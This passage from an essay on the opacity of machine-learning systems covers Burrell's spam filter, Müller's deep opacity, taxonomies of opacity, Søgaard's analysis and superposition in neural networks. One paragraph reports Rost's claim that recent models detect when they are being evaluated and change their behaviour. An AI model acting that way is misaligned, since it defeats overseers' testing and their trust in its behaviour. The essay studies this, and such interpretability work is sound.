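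Two of the filter's weights look like nonsense until someone finds out how the software prepared the emails. They belong to "nbsp" and "basenumb", which are among its fifteen strongest signs of spam but aren't English words. "Nbsp" is web-page code for a space. In the sample email the software turned the product name "EC2" into "ecnumb", so "basenumb" is presumably what was left of "base64", a common method for encoding attachments. With that explanation both weights look sensible, since spammers may well have sent more web pages and attachments than other people did.

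The weight for "Nigeria" may have an equally ordinary explanation. Training sets all the weights together, so a word that nearly always appears alongside "dollar" and "please" may add little information beyond what those words already provide. An investigator could test this by counting the emails that contain "Nigeria" and checking which other words they contain, or by retraining the filter without "dollar" and seeing whether the weight for "Nigeria" rises. This would take an afternoon, so this part of the filter is opaque only in practice.

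Burrell could reply that the afternoon's work would still not produce the kind of reason people want, because nobody will ever find the idea of a confidence trick in the filter. That is true, but it isn't ignorance. The filter contains no such idea, and someone who has read all 1,899 weights knows this. That reader may have an excellent case for refusing to let the filter judge people, but the objection would be that its reasons are bad, not that they can't be found out.

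### Whether the mismatch is permanent

Burrell argues that the mismatch is different from secrecy and illiteracy, that it affects experts, and that some complexity is unavoidable in models accurate enough to be useful. The last claim comes closest to saying that the opacity is permanent, but it holds only if people insist on that accuracy. A spam filter that used only twenty words would be easy to understand but would let through more spam.

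She doesn't claim that no expert could ever explain a complex model. She offers no proof of such a limit and doesn't specify what tools the expert may use. Engineers can also reduce the mismatch between models and human reasoning by building models that suit it better, and people can reduce it by learning new concepts that suit the models.

Later writers have turned Burrell's description into both stronger and weaker claims. *Data over dialogue* (2025), on artificial intelligence in medicine, calls the mismatch "cognitive mismatch" and says that it occurs when a system's reasoning "cannot be explained in terms that fall within the parameters of human understanding". Her own spam filter does not meet this definition, because people can easily understand that "the word 'our' adds 0.50".

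*Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) distinguishes accidental opacity, which comes from secrecy, poor documentation or bad design, from "per se" opacity, which comes from the complexity of the model. It recommends managing per se opacity rather than trying to eliminate it. This may be wise advice for a hospital that must decide soon whether to use a system for reading X-rays, but a model's complexity alone doesn't show that researchers will be unable to explain it.

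By contrast, *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that engineers can address both technical illiteracy and the mismatch by building systems that explain their own decisions. This would help a user who can't program. It would do less to resolve Burrell's complaint about the filter, because an accurate automatic explanation would list the words and their weights, which she already had.

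Wood and Rebera instead count size as a source of opacity in practice, since someone may be competent to understand a model but unable to get through all its parts, especially if its makers replace it every few weeks. They think machine-learning systems are often opaque in principle, because these systems have determined part of their own programs and nobody may know which parts came from people and which from the data. But the spam filter's 1,899 weights also came from the data, without anyone overseeing each adjustment, and people can read every one of them. A lack of human oversight during training therefore does not by itself show that nobody could understand the result.

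Burrell's evidence therefore shows opacity in practice. The digit network is opaque to someone who looks at its weights, and the spam filter is opaque, if at all, to someone who hasn't investigated where its weights came from. Her two examples are too small to settle whether larger networks are opaque in some more lasting way, and she doesn't claim they do.

Her test has a related limitation. Even with published code and the right training, a reader may still lack the necessary instruments. In 1600 the best-educated doctor in Europe, with full access to a drop of blood, could not have found the red cells in it without a microscope, which revealed them later that century.

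### Müller and the limits of what data can reveal

Unlike Burrell, the philosopher Vincent Müller claims that one kind of opacity is permanent. He added it to two classic kinds in *Deep opacity undermines data protection and explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) and developed all three in more detail in *Deep opacity in AI* (2025). Opacity is "shallow" if the people affected by a system don't know what it does but the institution using it could find out. It is "standard", or black-box, if the experts don't know either, and "deep" if even the experts "cannot possibly know what the system might do".

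Shallow opacity covers much the same ground as secrecy and technical illiteracy, from the point of view of the person at the bank counter. Müller thinks Burrell's opening definition, which concerns someone who receives a decision without knowing how the system reached it, describes only this special case. This is a fair comment on her definition, but her account of the mismatch plainly covers experts too.

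Müller is less clear about whether standard opacity can be overcome. He writes that it concerns what experts can know "even after research", which suggests that research won't remove it. But when he introduces deep opacity, he contrasts it with opacity that an expert analyst can overcome. On the second reading, standard opacity is opacity in practice, and only deep opacity is permanent.

Deep opacity, as Müller describes it, concerns privacy rather than the workings of a trained network. His examples are questions about data, such as whether a set of medical records is really anonymous. An analyst can say what today's methods reveal about the people in the records, but not what future methods will reveal or what will come out when somebody combines the records with another database. Organisations have released data that they believed to be safe, and other people have later identified individuals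 in it. Patients can't give informed consent to uses that nobody can foresee.

This is a good argument for caution about data, but it doesn't apply to networks. Deep opacity is about everything that anyone might ever do with the data, whereas an engineer who asks how a network recognises a 7 is asking about a fixed object. Her answer could be complete even if somebody later found a surprising use for the network.

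Even there, experts can sometimes set a limit in advance, by a method that Müller himself recommends. Suppose a survey asks an embarrassing yes-or-no question, and each person secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails toss again and let the second coin answer for them. If a share *p* of the people would truthfully say yes, the expected share of yes answers is

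*p*/2 + 1/4

If 40% say yes, the researchers can infer that *p* is about 30%. But they learn little about any one person. Someone whose true answer is yes says yes three times in four, and someone whose true answer is no says yes one time in four. A yes is therefore three times as likely from the first person as from the second, and it raises the chance that the true answer is yes from 30% to about 56%. No future method can get more than this factor of three from one answer, because the coin flip removed the rest of the information before anyone recorded it. Müller's "cannot possibly know" is too strong for data collected this way, though it may well hold for the enormous collections he has in mind.

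### Eight sources

Burrell's three obstacles leave out some ordinary reasons why people fail to understand a machine. In *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) list eight reasons, each with suggestions for engineers. They call the first two in the table below architectural, the next three analytical and the last three socio-technical.

| Source | Example | Suggested remedy |
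|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A network with millions of interacting parameters | Simplify the model, or explain only the parts that matter |
| Foreign representation | A network that responds to patterns with no meaning for people | Match the patterns to human concepts, or invent new concepts |
| Missing skills and knowledge | A user who can't program | Education, or trust in experts |
| Missing tools | A system that nobody has yet found a way to display | Develop the tools |
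| Lacking resources | An analysis that needs too much computing power | More resources, or a less demanding model |
| Epistemic dependence | A programmer who relies on a colleague's code | Work together, or defer to the colleague |
| Lost knowledge | Old business software whose programmers have retired | Reverse engineering and better documentation |
| Intentional concealment | A secret credit-scoring formula | Disclosure laws, open source, reverse engineering |

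Missing tools are the most useful addition because they fill the gap in Burrell's test. Lost knowledge can make a machine more opaque even when the machine itself hasn't changed. Much business software still runs on COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s. The people who wrote that software understood it, but firms now struggle to find people who can maintain it.

Mann and colleagues also divide Burrell's mismatch into complexity and foreign representation, and her two demonstrations happen to illustrate one each. The spam filter is complex because it uses a long list of words, though the words themselves are familiar. The digit network has only 25 hidden units, but no familiar words describe what they represent. An engineer could make the filter easier to understand by shortening its list, but removing ten of the network's units would leave the other fifteen just as hard to interpret.

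Foreign representation covers two situations. In the first, a network has an ordinary concept, such as "tree", but stores it in an unfamiliar form, spread over many neurons. Researchers can then try to find the pattern that corresponds to the word. In the second, the network responds to something for which people have no concept, such as a faint texture that they can't see but that changes how the network classifies a photograph. Mann and colleagues suggest that people might add new concepts to their language for such things, and settle for an approximation if some prove untranslatable, though they don't say that any will. They are more definite about resources, noting that some computing problems are intractable, so supplying enough computing power may be impossible.

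Rost adds a source of opacity that is on none of these lists. According to Rost, recent models can detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and full access to the weights and training records doesn't solve the problem. This makes it harder to learn about a model by testing its behaviour. It wouldn't mislead someone who could read the learned program directly, so it matters most while nobody can. Rost hypothesises more broadly, from six cases rated by one person, that disclosure helps less as systems become more capable than their overseers.

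### Access, meaning and the world outside the model

Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, think Burrell's typology is not detailed enough and focuses too much on the inside of the machine. They classify opacity by what a person fails to understand rather than by what prevents her from understanding it. Access opacity means she lacks access to the system's structure and functioning, semantic opacity means she does not know what its information means, and link opacity means she cannot learn from the system about the thing it models. They treat Burrell's three obstacles as causes of access opacity.

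Access to a machine-learning system can mean access to the training data, the procedure that learns from the data, or the resulting model. People can also describe the procedure and the model at five levels, from the general task down to the physical operation of the hardware. The levels a person needs depend on her job, much as Zednik argued that the relevant elements do.

One form of access opacity in the training data is irreversible. Software often converts data into a form that suits the learning procedure, and Facchini and Termine point out that people usually can't convert it back. The spam filter, for example, turns each email into a list of ones and zeros that doesn't preserve word order or distinguish "$100" from "$8 million", so many different emails produce the same list. Even an expert couldn't recover the original email from the list alone. But this limits our knowledge of the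 email, not of the filter, and the limit disappears if somebody has kept a copy of the email.

Semantic opacity is closer to what Burrell found in the digit network. Facchini and Termine write that the numbers in a neural network are there because they reduce the error, and that they have no standard interpretation. Both the system's information and the steps between one piece of information and the next may be opaque in this way. In the spam filter, each input has a plain meaning, but no person would argue by adding the weight of "click" to the weight of "our".

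Link opacity matters when scientists want to use a model to learn about the world. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who argues that what she calls link uncertainty, rather than complexity in itself, limits scientific understanding. Facchini and Termine explain link uncertainty as a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it represents. They give the example of a molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease. A simple decision tree may be no better for this than a deep network, because neither shows the mechanism. But researchers who study human vision sometimes find neural networks more transparent than systems of written rules, because the networks suggest how something built like a brain could see.

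The spam filter is opaque in this way even to someone who knows every weight. Deleting "please" from the scam letter changes how the filter classifies it, but the letter is still a scam. She can predict exactly how the filter will classify any email and still not know why spammers use the word "our" so often.

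## Why developers cannot read the networks they train

The developers of a large neural network know its parameters as exactly as Burrell knew the weights of her spam filter, but they can't say how it writes a paragraph. The usual explanation starts with the fact that nobody wrote the network's program.

### A program without an author

The argument runs as follows.

1. Training produced the learned program, and no person wrote it.
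2. Training rewards correct outputs. The error score usually includes nothing about how easily a person could follow the calculation.
3. Very different calculations can produce the same outputs, and many of them do not proceed by steps that people have names for.
4. The parts of a trained network therefore need not match any human concept.

The second premise describes a common practice that developers can depart from. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that adding a penalty for large activations to the error score of its very small networks stops their neurons from responding to several unrelated things. The penalty also makes the outputs less accurate, which is one reason developers of commercial models might not want it.

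The conclusion also doesn't rule out that some of what a network learns matches human concepts. Elhage and colleagues point out that some neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google, clearly detect curves, and that researchers have found similar neurons in separately trained networks. Detecting curves is presumably useful to almost any system that recognises objects, so training can produce curve detectors without any instruction to use human concepts.

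Something that nobody designed can still be understood. Nobody designed the human heart, and natural selection favoured hearts that kept people alive, whether or not anatomists could easily understand them. William Harvey still showed in 1628 that the heart pumps blood around the body in a circuit, a simple plan that he had no guarantee of finding.

### The comparison with compiled software

Most software that people buy is also hard to read, even though people wrote it. Programmers write source code with names and comments that explain it, and a compiler translates the code into basic instructions for the computer. This translation removes the comments and usually most of the names.

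Suppose a tax program charges 20% of any income above 10,000. After compilation, its instructions compare the number in one memory location with 10,000, return zero if it is no larger, and otherwise subtract 10,000 and multiply by 0.2. A decompiler, a program that translates such instructions back into something like source code, might produce:

if *a* > 10,000, return 0.2 × (*a* − 10,000); otherwise return 0

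An analyst reading this line can guess that *a* is an income, so missing names and comments can't be the only reason networks are hard to read.

The usual reply is that compiled code keeps its programmers' modular design. They divided the work into functions small enough to write and test separately, and most of these divisions survive compilation. But compilers often merge functions to make a program faster, and some companies scramble their code to hinder competitors. Analysts can still work out what such programs do, though it takes longer.

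Two other differences seem more important. First, a decompiler relies on the known rules by which compilers turn conditions and loops into instructions, whereas a network has no original source code to recover and researchers have no agreed language in which to write a replacement. Second, a network may store several things in the same numbers at once, in which case an analyst can't understand it by labelling the numbers one by one. Elhage and colleagues compare dividing a network's activations into understandable parts with dividing a computer's memory into variables, but in compiled software each variable normally has its own memory location for as long as the program needs it.

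### Five suspected causes

Søgaard asks which properties of neural networks are enough to make a model opaque, and distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts can't say, on inspection, why in general it gives a certain output for an input. It is training-opaque if they can't say, on inspection, how in general the training data produced its parameters. Doctors give similar explanations when they justify a diagnosis by pointing to a patch on an X-ray, or by saying that earlier patients with the same symptoms had the disease.

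Other writers have blamed five properties, and Søgaard reaches a verdict on each.

| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The model has very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | It passes on numbers that can take any value in a range | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | It can draw distinctions that no weighted sum can | No | No |
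| Instrumentality | Its parameters have no defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | It learns from small batches in a particular order | No | Yes, unless the order is guaranteed not to affect the result |

To test whether a property makes a model opaque, Søgaard adds it to a small model that people understand and considers whether the result is opaque. He starts with Naive Bayes and the decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. Removing one property at a time would be a poor test. If a book is hard to read because of both its subject and its long sentences, shortening the sentences won't make it easy, and someone might wrongly conclude that their length was never a problem.

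Continuity does not by itself make a model opaque, since people understand small Naive Bayes models, which use continuous probabilities. Nonlinearity does not either, since people can read a small decision tree that picks out red cylinders and blue boxes, which no weighted sum can do. People can also follow a short series of thresholds. In one of Søgaard's examples, a number *x* becomes 3*x* + 4 if it is above 30 and otherwise stays the same. If the result is above 15, the model multiplies it by 4 and adds 3. With a little work, a reader can see that the model returns *x* up to 15, 4*x* + 3 from there to 30, and 12*x* + 19 above that.

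To test instrumentality, Søgaard compares a neuron in a network to a compound quantity such as mass, which is volume multiplied by density. A decision tree that splits on mass is no harder to understand than one that splits on volume and density. This comparison is less convincing than the others, because physicists have a word for mass and know its role in many other calculations. A neuron that computes 0.37 times one input minus 1.62 times another is just as simple, but nobody has a use for it outside the network.

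Incremental training affects only whether we can explain how a model got its parameters. Even a network with two parameters can be training-opaque, because training may have adjusted each one on millions of examples, in an order nobody recorded. Some methods learn step by step but always reach the same result, whatever the order of the examples. Søgaard's example is ID5R, a method for building decision trees.

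### A billion parameters and one sentence

Size is the only property Søgaard finds sufficient for inference-opacity. His example is a Naive Bayes model that judges film reviews. If a 50-word review contains four positive words and two negative ones, a person can say that the positive words outweighed the negative ones. As reviews get longer, the lists of positive and negative words grow until nobody can keep them in mind. The model is still not training-opaque, because anyone can check a single parameter by counting words in the training data.

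Even a billion parameters would probably not make this model opaque in the sense that worries developers, because its whole method can be stated in one sentence. The model starts with the ratio of positive to negative reviews, multiplies it by a fixed ratio for each word in the review, and answers "positive" if the result is above 1. Suppose the two kinds of review are equally common. If "good" is three times as common in positive reviews and "dull" is five times as common in negative ones, a review with just these two words scores 3/5, and the model calls it negative. Anyone who knows the method can tell that deleting "dull" would multiply the score by 5, without looking at any other word.

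An election with thirty million votes has too many causes for anyone to survey, but people don't usually call the count opaque, because they know that each vote adds one to a candidate's total and that the votes don't affect one another. A supporter of the verdict could answer that knowing the method isn't the same as knowing why it gave a particular result, and that a very long review has too many reasons to survey, but the election also has too many causes to survey.

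In a neural network, the effect of one number often depends on the others. In the network for coloured shapes, changing the colour from blue to red raises the output from 0 to 1 if the object is a cylinder, but lowers it from 1 to 0 if the object is a box. Colour therefore makes no separate contribution to the output. Søgaard grants that such dependencies add to a network's complexity, but in his test he considers size without them.

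He also considers the objection that the five properties may be harmless individually but make a model opaque in combination. He replies that other methods share many of these properties, and that he has found no small inference-opaque model in the literature. He suggests, as an empirical hypothesis, that none exists. Burrell's digit network is a possible counterexample, since it is harder to understand than her spam filter but no larger.

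If size is what makes a network unreadable, the remedy is to summarise it. Søgaard compares this to summarising a long novel in one page, where a shorter summary has to leave more out. Engineers can sometimes delete 95% of a network's parameters with only a small drop in performance, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000. However, one sentence could fully describe the film-review model's method, which suggests that the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much there is to explain.

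### How it learned and what it learned

Florian Boge, whose distinction Greif borrows, divided the problem differently in 2022, into how-opacity and what-opacity. How-opacity concerns the way a network changes in response to data, and what-opacity concerns what it has learned from them. Søgaard finds these loosely related but not identical to training-opacity and inference-opacity. Boge thinks what-opacity is unique to deep neural networks (those with several layers), while researchers commonly attribute inference-opacity to other methods too.

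The giant film-review model is inference-opaque by Søgaard's standard, but it has little or no what-opacity. People know what it has learned, which is how often each word appears in each kind of review.

Boge takes his main examples from particle physics. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on only basic measurements of simulated particle collisions, such as the momentum of each track. It outperformed the older methods, and adding quantities that physicists calculate from these measurements, such as the mass of a particle that had already decayed, improved it only slightly. The researchers concluded that the network had learned equivalent quantities by itself. Another team removed the information about one physical quantity at a time from the data. In one version of the task, the network could no longer recognise the collisions of interest without the mass, so the team learned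 that it had been using the mass without studying its neurons or its training. However, the team already knew which quantities to try, and Boge worries about discoveries for which physicists have no such list.

Gim, in *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, uses Boge's distinction to argue that many current explanation methods leave the structure a network has learned largely unresolved. Several pairs of terms are now in use. According to Beisbart (2026), "opacity" can be either an umbrella term for people's various difficulties with machine learning or the name of one specific problem that helps to explain them. What-opacity is a good candidate for that problem because it applies to the networks that puzzle their developers and not to every long list of numbers.

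### Why a complete training record is not an explanation

Suppose a company kept every batch of examples in order, along with every change to every parameter. The final value of any weight would then be a simple sum:

final weight = starting weight + change 1 + change 2 + … + last change

The developers could look up when a weight changed and which examples changed it. But each change also depended on the other parameters at that moment. In the introduction's training example, training raised the neuron's weights because its output was too low. If the bias had been 0.2 instead of −0.3, the output would have been exactly right and the same example would have changed nothing. To explain one weight, the developers must explain many others at every step. Søgaard estimates that a summary of the training of *n* parameters on *m* batches has to cover at least *m* × *n*² interactions, which is a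 billion billion if *n* and *m* are both a million.

Searching such a record with a faster computer could show how a network got its parameters, but explaining how the network works is a separate task. Søgaard points out that a computer choosing random starting values for a network could, with a tiny but real probability, choose exactly the parameters of a trained one. The two networks would do the same thing and be equally hard to read, although one had no training to record. Conversely, Burrell's second training run had a different history but produced a network that did the same job. Similarly, a list of every mutation in the ancestry of swallows would show when their wings changed, but a biologist would still need aerodynamics to explain how the birds fly.

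Training records still help developers, who can compare saved copies of a network to find out when it acquired an ability, or retrain it without certain documents to see whether it can still state a fact. But they have to be careful about attributing a network's behavior to individual examples because, according to Søgaard, two networks with different random starting values will be influenced by different examples even if they receive the same data in the same order.

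### Three features in two dimensions

According to the no-author argument, a network's parts need not match human concepts, but the argument does not cover what the parts might do instead. One proposal is that networks store more features than they have neurons. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as whether a text is in French. Elhage and colleagues admit that the word is hard to define well. Their working definition, which they call slightly circular, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron.

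The proposal assumes that a network represents each feature as a direction. If a layer has two numbers and a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), the feature adds 0.6 to the first number and 0.8 to the second when it is fully active. Two features can have perpendicular directions, so that neither disturbs the other, but in two dimensions a third can't be perpendicular to both, just as three lines on a sheet of paper can't all be perpendicular to one another.

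A layer can still store three features if they share the space. Suppose feature 1 means that a text is in French, feature 2 that it mentions a dog and feature 3 that it quotes a price. Their directions are 120 degrees apart:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer stores a text by adding the directions of the active features. The next layer reads out a feature by multiplying the two stored numbers by the matching numbers in that feature's direction, adding the products, and replacing a negative result with zero.

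| Active features | Stored numbers | Readout before the threshold | Readout after the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

If only one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly, because the threshold removes the unwanted −0.5s. If two are active, it recovers each at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel out, and the layer can't distinguish text with all three features from text with none.

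Researchers call this arrangement superposition. A developer who prints the two stored numbers may badly misread them. If the first number is 0.5, the text could be in French and mention a dog, or it could be only half in French. If the first number is −0.5, the text could mention a dog or a price. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things in this way is called polysemantic.

The arrangement pays off if the features are rare. Suppose each is fully active with probability *p*, independently of the others, and otherwise absent. The table gives a squared error of 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, so the average error is

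1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³

The alternative is to store two features perfectly and always guess the average for the third, which gives an average error of *p*(1 − *p*). The two errors are equal when *p* is one third. For features active half the time, sharing raises the error from 0.25 to about 0.56. For features active 1% of the time, sharing cuts it from 0.0099 to about 0.00015. Many features of language are far rarer than that, since most sentences don't mention any given person or place.

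How much a network can recover also depends on how it reads the features out. If at most two of the three features are ever active, the two stored numbers determine their strengths exactly, and a more complicated calculation than the one in the table could recover them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) organises the theory around this point. If a single weighted sum per feature has to work for every combination, the number of dimensions must grow almost as fast as the square of the number of features active at once. With more elaborate methods, it can grow roughly in proportion to the number of active features.

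In both cases the total number of features can be enormous. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) concludes that the number a layer can store and read out grows exponentially with its dimensions, provided only a few are active at a time. The directions must overlap somewhat, however. If *n* directions share *d* dimensions, a standard inequality called the Welch bound says that some pair must have an overlap (the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring its sign) of at least

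√((*n* − *d*) / (*d*(*n* − 1)))

For three directions in two dimensions this gives 0.5, the overlap in the example. For 100,000 directions in 100 dimensions, the formula shows that at least one pair must have an overlap of about 0.1, which puts their angle about six degrees from perpendicular. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore quotes a mistaken estimate when it says that 100 dimensions could easily hold that many directions at angles of 88 to 92 degrees. The mistake does not undermine the general idea, because language models have thousands of dimensions, which allow much smaller overlaps.

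### The toy models of 2022

Researchers had suspected for years that networks store features this way. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, set out to demonstrate it in networks small enough to see every weight. They invented the features, so they knew in advance what each network had to represent. Each network compressed a list of feature strengths into fewer numbers and then estimated the original list from them, using the same calculation as in the table plus a bias for each feature.

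In one experiment, a network had to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When all five were usually active, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and did not represent the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Networks without the threshold never stored more features than they had dimensions. For three equally rare and equally important features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is the triangle in the worked example.

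The changes from one arrangement to another were often sudden, and Elhage and colleagues compare them to phase changes such as the melting of ice. This gives them some hope that a network may, under some conditions, have no superposition at all.

Another experiment tested whether a network can calculate with features that share neurons. The network had to compute the absolute values of 100 numbers, which means removing any minus signs, with only 40 neurons. The obvious method uses two neurons per number, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 numbers. Each neuron served one feature when the inputs were usually active, but every neuron served many when the inputs were very rarely active.

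Later work complicated this result by showing that whether training leads to superposition depends on details such as the error score, even in a small network. Shi and colleagues describe how, in 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a threshold to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which seemed to show that it was calculating in superposition. A 2026 study then found that the network's wiring had accidentally changed the task, and that its advantage vanished when the researchers corrected this. Another 2026 study used the corrected task with an error score that gives more weight to large errors. That network did share its neurons, with each feature using five to seven neurons and each neuron serving ten to twelve features.

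Elhage and colleagues warned in 2022 that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They also knew what the features were, an advantage that developers of large models lack.

### Evidence from large language models

The evidence for superposition in large models is strongest at their final stage, where the network scores every possible next token. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) notes that a language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions, so if each token has its own direction, some directions must overlap. The paper proposes that this crowding helps explain why wider models make smaller errors. Shi and colleagues accept that the measurements support this reading of the final stage, but point out that the measurements use tokens as the features and don't cover the intermediate layers, where most of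 the calculation happens.

Much of the case for superposition in those layers rests on polysemantic neurons, which can also have other causes. Suppose two neurons represent two features with the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The directions are perpendicular, so there is no crowding and a network can read out both features perfectly, but each neuron still responds to both features. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from such rotations, how much from random effects of training and how much from a shortage of dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls superposition in large language models "a hypothesis, not an established fact".

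Some apparent cases of superposition have a simpler explanation. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined neurons that respond to a word such as "bank" in two different senses, which standard measures count as superposition. Most of these neurons responded to the word itself, whatever it meant, and only a small share seemed to show genuine superposition.

Individual neurons have also proved more informative than the theory led people to expect. *Mechanistic Indicators* says that superposition makes it "effectively impossible" to match particular neurons with particular features. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model matched its verbs to singular or plural subjects. Small groups of neurons also handled single steps of a geography question, such as getting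 from a city to its state. The team found that neurons described the model as compactly as the features from sparse autoencoders, tools designed to undo superposition. These results suggest that researchers gave up on reading neurons too early, though they don't refute superposition, because the neurons that handle grammar may do other jobs on other texts.

The overlaps may be more than interference. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs that models place related features at an angle that reflects their relationship, instead of keeping all features as nearly perpendicular as possible. Some features may also span more than one direction. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, although researchers disagree about how to interpret it. A developer who expected one direction per concept could find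 every direction and still misdescribe how the model handles the days of the week.

Superposition hides features without necessarily destroying them, so if it is common, it would make networks opaque in practice. Elhage and colleagues think that developers could either build networks without superposition or find the directions that represent features afterwards, but that both would be very difficult for large models. They also predicted that superposition would be less common in models that use only a few of their experts for each token, such as Mistral Large 4, because extra neurons in these models need little computing power. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

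## What it means for understanding to be impossible in principle

If superposition only hides a network's features, a good enough tool could find them. Some philosophers suspect that parts of machine learning will stay opaque no matter what tools people build. Others call a computation "essentially" opaque merely because it is too long for a person to follow. These claims conflict less than they seem, because "cannot be understood" has at least four meanings.

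### Four meanings of "cannot"

Mistral Large 4, with its 1.05 trillion downloadable parameters, is a good test case for all four.

Understanding the model would be logically impossible if the idea contradicted itself, like the idea of a triangle with four corners. Nobody has found such a contradiction. The model has a finite number of parameters, and every step of a run has a definite result. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) similarly argue that no contradiction follows from supposing that someone reaches and checks every step of a simulation. Mathematicians have proved that no single method can answer certain questions about all possible programs, but this doesn't rule out understanding one particular program.

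Understanding might instead require more computing than anyone could ever carry out. If a model has 50,000 possible tokens, a list of its outputs for every text of twenty tokens would have 50,000²⁰ entries, or about 10⁹⁴. A machine that added a billion billion entries a second would need about 10⁷⁶ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. No one will ever understand the model by listing everything it does. But understanding may not require a complete list, since schoolchildren learn to multiply twenty-digit numbers even though no one could list the products of all pairs of them.

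A task can also be easy for a computer but take a person more than a lifetime. To produce one token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its 49 billion active parameters. A person who spent ten seconds on each parameter would need about 15,500 years.

Finally, people may currently lack the tools they need. Mistral's engineers have computers that do those sums in a fraction of a second, but doing the sums doesn't explain how the model writes a computer program.

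| What prevents understanding | The trillion-parameter network | Opacity in principle? |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Nobody has found a contradiction in the idea of understanding it | It would be |
| The limits of feasible computation | They rule out listing all its outputs, but nobody has shown that they rule out explaining it | It would be, if no quicker method could exist |
| Human memory and lifespan | They prevent an unaided person from following even one run | Only if instruments could never make up for them |
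| Present tools | They do not yet provide a full explanation | No |

A system would clearly be opaque in principle if understanding it involved a logical contradiction, since no tool could remove the contradiction. A limit on feasible computation would also make a system opaque in principle, but a faster method counts as a better tool, so anyone who claims such a limit has to show that no faster method exists. A system is not opaque in principle just because the tools for understanding it don't exist yet, even if they take centuries to develop.

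Human limits are the hardest case. A computer can carry out billions of steps for a person, but that person still has to take in the explanation. If the shortest adequate explanation of a model filled a billion pages, no tool could make it short enough to read and still adequate. The model would then be opaque in principle to humans because of the length of its explanation, not the number of its steps. Nobody has shown that Mistral's model requires such a long explanation.

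Writers who call understanding impossible often mean that it is beyond human limits. Durán and Formanek consider several readings of "impossible" in Humphreys' definition of essential opacity. They reject the logical reading because almost nothing would count as opaque under it. A metaphysical reading would need an account of human nature, which philosophers have disputed since Aristotle, and a physical reading would depend on which theory of physics people accept. They settle on a common-sense reading, in which "impossible" means impossible for people with finite time, space and mental abilities. Schliesser leaves open whether such opacity comes from physical reality or only from a judgement that following the steps would take more effort than it is worth.

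### Humphreys and Stöckler on what people could do in principle

In 2000 the philosopher Manfred Stöckler wrote that people could, in principle, work out everything in a simulation without using computers. Humphreys calls this a philosophical fantasy. He makes the same complaint about Frigg and Reiss, who imagined a future computer that could instantly calculate every state of a system.

Humphreys objects that these claims idealise the knower too much. If people could in principle work out a simulation by hand, there must be some possible person who does it. That person would need an enormous memory and enormous calculating speed. In a later essay, which Durán and Formanek quote, Humphreys says that humans can no more have these attributes "in principle" than they can see atoms. A being who had them would differ from humans in more than patience, so we can't infer what people can know from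 what it could do.

Humphreys accepts some idealisation, and the right degree depends on the purpose. Economists, for example, long studied perfectly rational buyers and sellers, while behavioural economists now study less perfect ones. Humphreys also accepts arguments about what is possible in principle when they show that some knowledge is out of reach. This is reasonable, because if even a being with unlimited memory couldn't know something, no human could. Showing that such a being could know it, however, wouldn't show that a human could.

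Stöckler is right that a person could perform each individual step of a simulation. Humphreys himself mentions in a footnote that people worked through the first versions of two famous simulations by hand, Thomas Schelling's model of segregation and John Conway's Game of Life. In Schelling's model, households move if too few of their neighbours resemble them. In Conway's, cells on a grid live or die depending on the cells around them. The steps in Mistral's model are just as ordinary, though there are far more of them.

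### An immortal reader

A woman who lived forever but otherwise had ordinary human abilities could work out a 300-token answer from Mistral's model in about 4.7 million years, which is all that Stöckler's claim requires. Humphreys would rightly say that she isn't a possible person.

Even if she were immortal, the run would not be transparent to her by Humphreys' definition, which requires her to know all the relevant elements at one time. She would also need an unlimited memory, because she would forget how she began long before she finished the first token. She could write everything down, but at fifty lines a page her notes for that one token would fill nearly a billion pages, too many for her to know all at once.

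She could use her time better by doing science. She could change some of the parameters, see how the answers changed, look for patterns and invent words for them. After a million years of this she might well understand the model, but her success would come from her experiments and ideas, and mortal researchers can do experiments too.

### A team of a million

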